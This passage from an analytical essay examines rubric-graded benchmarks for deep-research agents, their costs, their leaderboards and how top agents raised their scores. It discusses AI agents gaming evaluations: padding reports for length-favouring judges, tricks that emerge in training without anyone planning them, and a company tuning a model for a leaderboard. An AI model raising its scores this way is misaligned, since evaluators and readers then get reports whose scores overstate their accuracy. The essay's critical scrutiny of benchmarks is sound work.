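Criteria can also be quite specific when developers generate them from evidence. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, a language model splits a topic into narrower questions, up to three levels deep, and keeps a question only if it finds documents that help to answer it. The narrowest questions become criteria, and the model then writes the research task they will be used to grade. The usual method starts with the task and derives the criteria from it, which can miss what a good answer needs. The finished *DEEPRUBRIC* rubrics are short, with seven criteria on average.

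The researchers tested these rubrics on 750 pairs of reports, each made up of an original and a copy in which they had replaced three to five facts, such as names and dates, with plausible errors. The judge failed to score the original higher in 46 pairs, compared with 99 when it used rubrics that a model wrote from the task and a web search. Judges did much worse in *Time to REFLECT*, where they missed more than half of the errors planted in reports, but those reports contained only one error each.

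Rubric writers can also learn from readers. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* trains a model to write criteria that agree with people's choices between two reports.

New York's hospital report cards count deaths, the outcome patients care about most, but the public rubrics for research agents score only the document. This leaves a large gap, because nobody checks whether the reader went on to make a better decision. The rubrics also cover the document itself incompletely, since most list far more merits than faults.

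### The price of an experiment

A college that changes its class sizes has to wait for the next edition of the rankings to see the effect, while a developer can grade a new version of an agent the same day. NVIDIA's product documentation includes a page on evaluating its agent with DeepResearch Bench. For one table, Yan and colleagues compared seven versions of DuMate, running each three times on the benchmark's 100 tasks, for a total of 2,100 reports. Grading 1,000 variants on DeepResearch Bench II would cost about $33,000.

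Grading is only part of the cost. The agent also has to write the reports, which can take over an hour each on some systems, according to Octen. Training costs vary widely. The *DEEPRUBRIC* researchers spent about $1,700 on training, while NVIDIA trained its model for about 25 hours on 128 high-end processors. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that raising scores is expensive, but that developers know much better how to do it than how to design meaningful benchmarks.

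A more serious objection is that quick experiments help honest developers too. A team that can test a better search method in an afternoon will find real improvements faster. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model implies that the outcome depends on whether tricks take less effort per point than good work does. On some rubrics they do, as the edited medical answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed.

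Training also removes an obstacle that slowed gaming in hospitals, where a manager had to think of a trick and then persuade the staff to use it. Some clinicians in New Zealand resisted. Training can produce a trick without anyone planning it or agreeing to it, as happened with the Python code in DR Tulu's survey articles.

### Checks that colleges and hospitals lacked

Outsiders can regrade a research agent's work. In July 2025, Du and colleagues published the raw reports and scores for the agents on their leaderboard, and in November they added ratings by human experts. Thaddeus had no such files when he checked Columbia's figures. Regrading can expose an invented score or a lenient judge, but a second judge using the same criteria will miss whatever those criteria omit.

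Organizers can also fix a flawed benchmark quickly. When Du and colleagues replaced their judge, they allowed three weeks for the switch, whereas U.S. News kept class size in its formula for 14 years after Clemson's method of managing it became public. New criteria take longer if experts write them, but Perplexity designed the process behind *DRACO* so that it could largely automate the production of new tasks, with human reviewers making the final check.

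Most students choose a college once, whereas customers use a research agent repeatedly. They notice if a report is slow to arrive, far too long or full of dead links, and can easily switch to a rival. Octen advertises reports in two or three minutes, although neither version of DeepResearch Bench gives points for speed.

Customers are much less likely to notice errors of fact. They usually request a report because they don't know the subject. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Deep Research Race Has a New Leaderboard* describes a reader who has two polished, confident reports with different conclusions and no obvious way to tell which to trust. Patients have the same difficulty judging surgeons, which is one reason states began publishing death rates.

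### Competing leaderboards

U.S. News dominates law school rankings, so a dean whose school falls has little else to cite. Business schools have several well-known rankings, so a dean can cite one that places the school higher. Research agents are more like business schools in this respect, since the *DRACO* paper compares its benchmark with 13 others.

Competition protects readers if the rubrics have different weaknesses, because a trick that works on one should fail on another. But it also lets each company advertise its score on the test that suits it best. The table combines scores from Sharma and colleagues, *DEEPRUBRIC*, *DuMate-DeepResearch* and Dupple's *How Leni beat Perplexity, Gemini and OpenAI*, a promotional article.

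| Benchmark | Google | OpenAI | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 48.8 | 46.9 | 42.3 |
| ResearchRubrics | 67.7 | 66.4 | 56.6 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | 44.6 | 45.4 | 38.6 |
| ResearchQA | 68.5 | 79.2 | 75.3 |
| DRACO | 59.0 | 52.1 | 70.5 |

Each company leads on at least one benchmark. Perplexity comes last on three and first on its own benchmark, although according to Dupple a smaller company's agent, Leni, has since passed it there with a score of 71.6. Product versions differ between rows, and OpenAI's ResearchQA score covers only 100 questions, so product updates and chance may explain some of the differences in ranking.

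A reversal can also reflect a legitimate difference in purpose. Ai2 ScholarQA, a tool for summarizing scientific literature, had the highest score (87.7) in *DEEPRUBRIC*'s comparison on a test of that skill. It scored only 36.1 on DeepResearch Bench, which covers topics ranging from finance to travel.

Deep Research Arena's *Ranked field report* ranks models by the results of 1,303 head-to-head matches. Claude Opus 4.6 is first with a rating of 1205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is second with 1192. Under the usual formula for such ratings, Claude Opus 4.6 would win about 52 percent of matches between the two.

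Several leaderboards offer less protection once developers prepare for all of them. Meituan evaluated its LongCat agent on three public benchmarks and one of its own, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*. If all the rubrics favor broad coverage, an agent that pads its reports could rise on every leaderboard.

### Changes at the top of DeepResearch Bench

The longest public record of this competition is the list of agents that have held or claimed first place on DeepResearch Bench.

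| Date | Agent in first place | Score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 (launch) | Google | 48.88 |
| November 14, 2025 | CellCog | Not stated |
| November 17, 2025 | ThinkDepth.ai | 52.43 |
| November 22, 2025 | Tavily | 52.44 |
| Undated | Baidu's Qianfan-DeepResearch Pro | 54.22 |
| March 12, 2026 | NVIDIA AI-Q | 55.95 |
| March 20, 2026 | Cellcog Max | 56.13 |
| April 13, 2026 | Grep | 56.23 |
| April 16, 2026 | Xiaoyi | 57.00 |
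| June 2026 | Baidu's DuMate | 58.03 |

The list is probably incomplete. Three other agents in Yan and colleagues' table scored between 57.06 and 57.27, so the lead may have changed again between April and June. The undated entry comes from AIgazine's *Baidu's Qianfan-DeepResearch Pro Claims #1 Spot on DeepResearch Benchmark*, and DuMate's score comes from its developers' own evaluation.

Chance could explain several changes of leader. Tavily, for example, led ThinkDepth.ai by only 0.01 points. If grading error is as large as on *DRACO*, the best of 1,000 equally good variants would score about 1 point too high, so chance can't explain the whole 9-point rise.

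Part of that rise must come from better underlying models, since the agents of 2026 are still compared with reference reports from April 2025. For example, an earlier version of NVIDIA's AI-Q scored 40.52 in August 2025, according to *Measuring Open-Source Llama Nemotron Models on DeepResearch Bench*, and the version that took first place seven months later scored 15 points higher.

DeepResearch Bench II provides a partial check, because its criteria come from articles by human experts. Six recent agents have scores on both versions.

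| Agent | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearch Bench II |
|---|---|---|
| DuMate | 58.03 | 61.95 |
| iFlow-Researcher | 57.08 | 59.91 |
| Xiaoyi | 57.00 | 58.72 |
| Octen | 56.31 | 55.58 |
| NVIDIA AI-Q | 55.95 | 54.50 |
| CMCC-DeepInsight | 55.24 | 55.39 |

Only the last two change places, so the agents have not just adapted to one judge's quirks. DuMate's reports also met 57.6 percent of the criteria for recalling information, compared with 40.0 percent for OpenAI's older agent, and 71.7 percent of the criteria for analysis, compared with 49.9 percent. A reader who wants a thorough report would probably consider this a real improvement. But the same group made both benchmarks, and a longer report is more likely to include the facts that experts mentioned.

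No public evidence shows that any of these leaders gamed the benchmark. The best-documented case of a company tuning a model for a leaderboard is still Meta's experimental version of Llama 4.

### How the leaders raised their scores

DuMate writes a rubric for each question. Some criteria stay fixed, such as whether every chapter has enough evidence. Others change after each round of searching to list the most important remaining gaps. The agent stops searching when it finds no more gaps or after 15 rounds of planning, then writes the report to meet the fixed criteria.

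Rubric criteria can make a report more careful. For a question about software tools that require little programming, one criterion called for comparing vendors' claims with independent research. The report then treated an advertised efficiency gain of 300 to 500 percent as an upper limit instead of a typical result.

Yan and colleagues measured how much the rubrics contributed by removing them.

| Version of DuMate | DeepResearch Bench |
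|---|---|
| Full system | 58.03 |
| No rubric while writing | 57.61 |
| No rubric at any stage | 57.53 |
| Four other models as the writer | 55.21 to 57.21 |

The rubrics added only half a point, and DuMate would have led the table without them. Changing the model that writes the report made a bigger difference. Without the rubrics, the agent still had its detailed outline, which may serve some of the same purposes. Yan and colleagues say that DuMate had no access to the benchmark's criteria or reference reports while writing. Its success is therefore weak evidence that agents can win by guessing what a grader will reward.

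The length of DuMate's reports is more worrying. Yan and colleagues present three examples and list word counts among the "output quality metrics". The English one, on ways to manufacture hollow motor shafts, has 68,000 words and 21 citations, or one for every 3,200 words. It would take about four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute, and few people with a decision to make would read it all. Reports by four commercial agents that Chen and colleagues examined had a median length of about 9,600 tokens, or roughly 7,000 English words, though the longest had 158,000 tokens. The three examples may not be typical of DuMate, and Han and colleagues found no link between length and quality scores on a different benchmark.

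NVIDIA's agent can run several complete research processes in parallel, choose one report as a base and add whatever is new in the others. A final step can then replace vague claims with numbers, add comparison tables and strengthen causal explanations. Biswas and colleagues describe both features as optional but also list them among the four ingredients central to the result. A customer who leaves them off is not using the configuration that ranked first.

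NVIDIA also used a judge model to choose training examples for their comprehensiveness, readability, accuracy and relevance. Liu and colleagues point out that such models tend to favor longer text. The agent also checks each report for a minimum length, though mainly to catch unfinished ones. All these steps could help a reader, but all except the judge's accuracy ratings could also raise a score without making the report more accurate.

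### Gains from synthetic rubrics

*DEEPRUBRIC* used its generated tasks and criteria to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It first trained the model to imitate GPT-5.1's work on 200 questions, then trained it on rubrics for the remaining 8,864.

| Stage of training | Average of three benchmarks | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with search | 40.6 | 18.2 |
| After imitating GPT-5.1 | 60.8 | 38.0 |
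| After 75 steps on rubrics | 67.1 | 41.9 |
| After 140 steps on rubrics | 68.3 | 43.6 |

Most of the gain on DeepResearch Bench came from imitation, before the model was exposed to any rubrics. Training for more than one pass through the questions did not help further and sometimes lowered scores. Doubling both the number of questions and the length of the run raised the average to 69.4, so the decline may come mostly from repeating questions.

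On a test of scientific questions, rubric training raised citation precision, roughly the share of citations that support their claims, from 83.9 to 91.5. The model used stored copies of Wikipedia and research papers during training but the live web during the test, so the improvement carried over to a different set of sources. However, the training reward included citation quality, so this measure is not fully held out.

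The clearest evidence that rubrics can improve an agent's work comes from tasks with definite answers, where padding can't make a wrong answer right. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* presents DeepVerifier, which checks an agent's work against a rubric and returns detailed comments so the agent can try again. This improved accuracy by 8 to 11 percent on difficult parts of two question sets.

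For long reports, the available evidence isn't enough to determine how much of the rise since 2025 is real. Neither Yan and colleagues nor Biswas and colleagues report a comparison by human readers. Experts could compare reports by the leaders of November 2025 and June 2026 on the same tasks, without knowing which agent wrote each one. They would need to count the false claims in each report and time how long they take to find the answer to the original question. The raw reports that developers submit should already contain most of the material for such a test.
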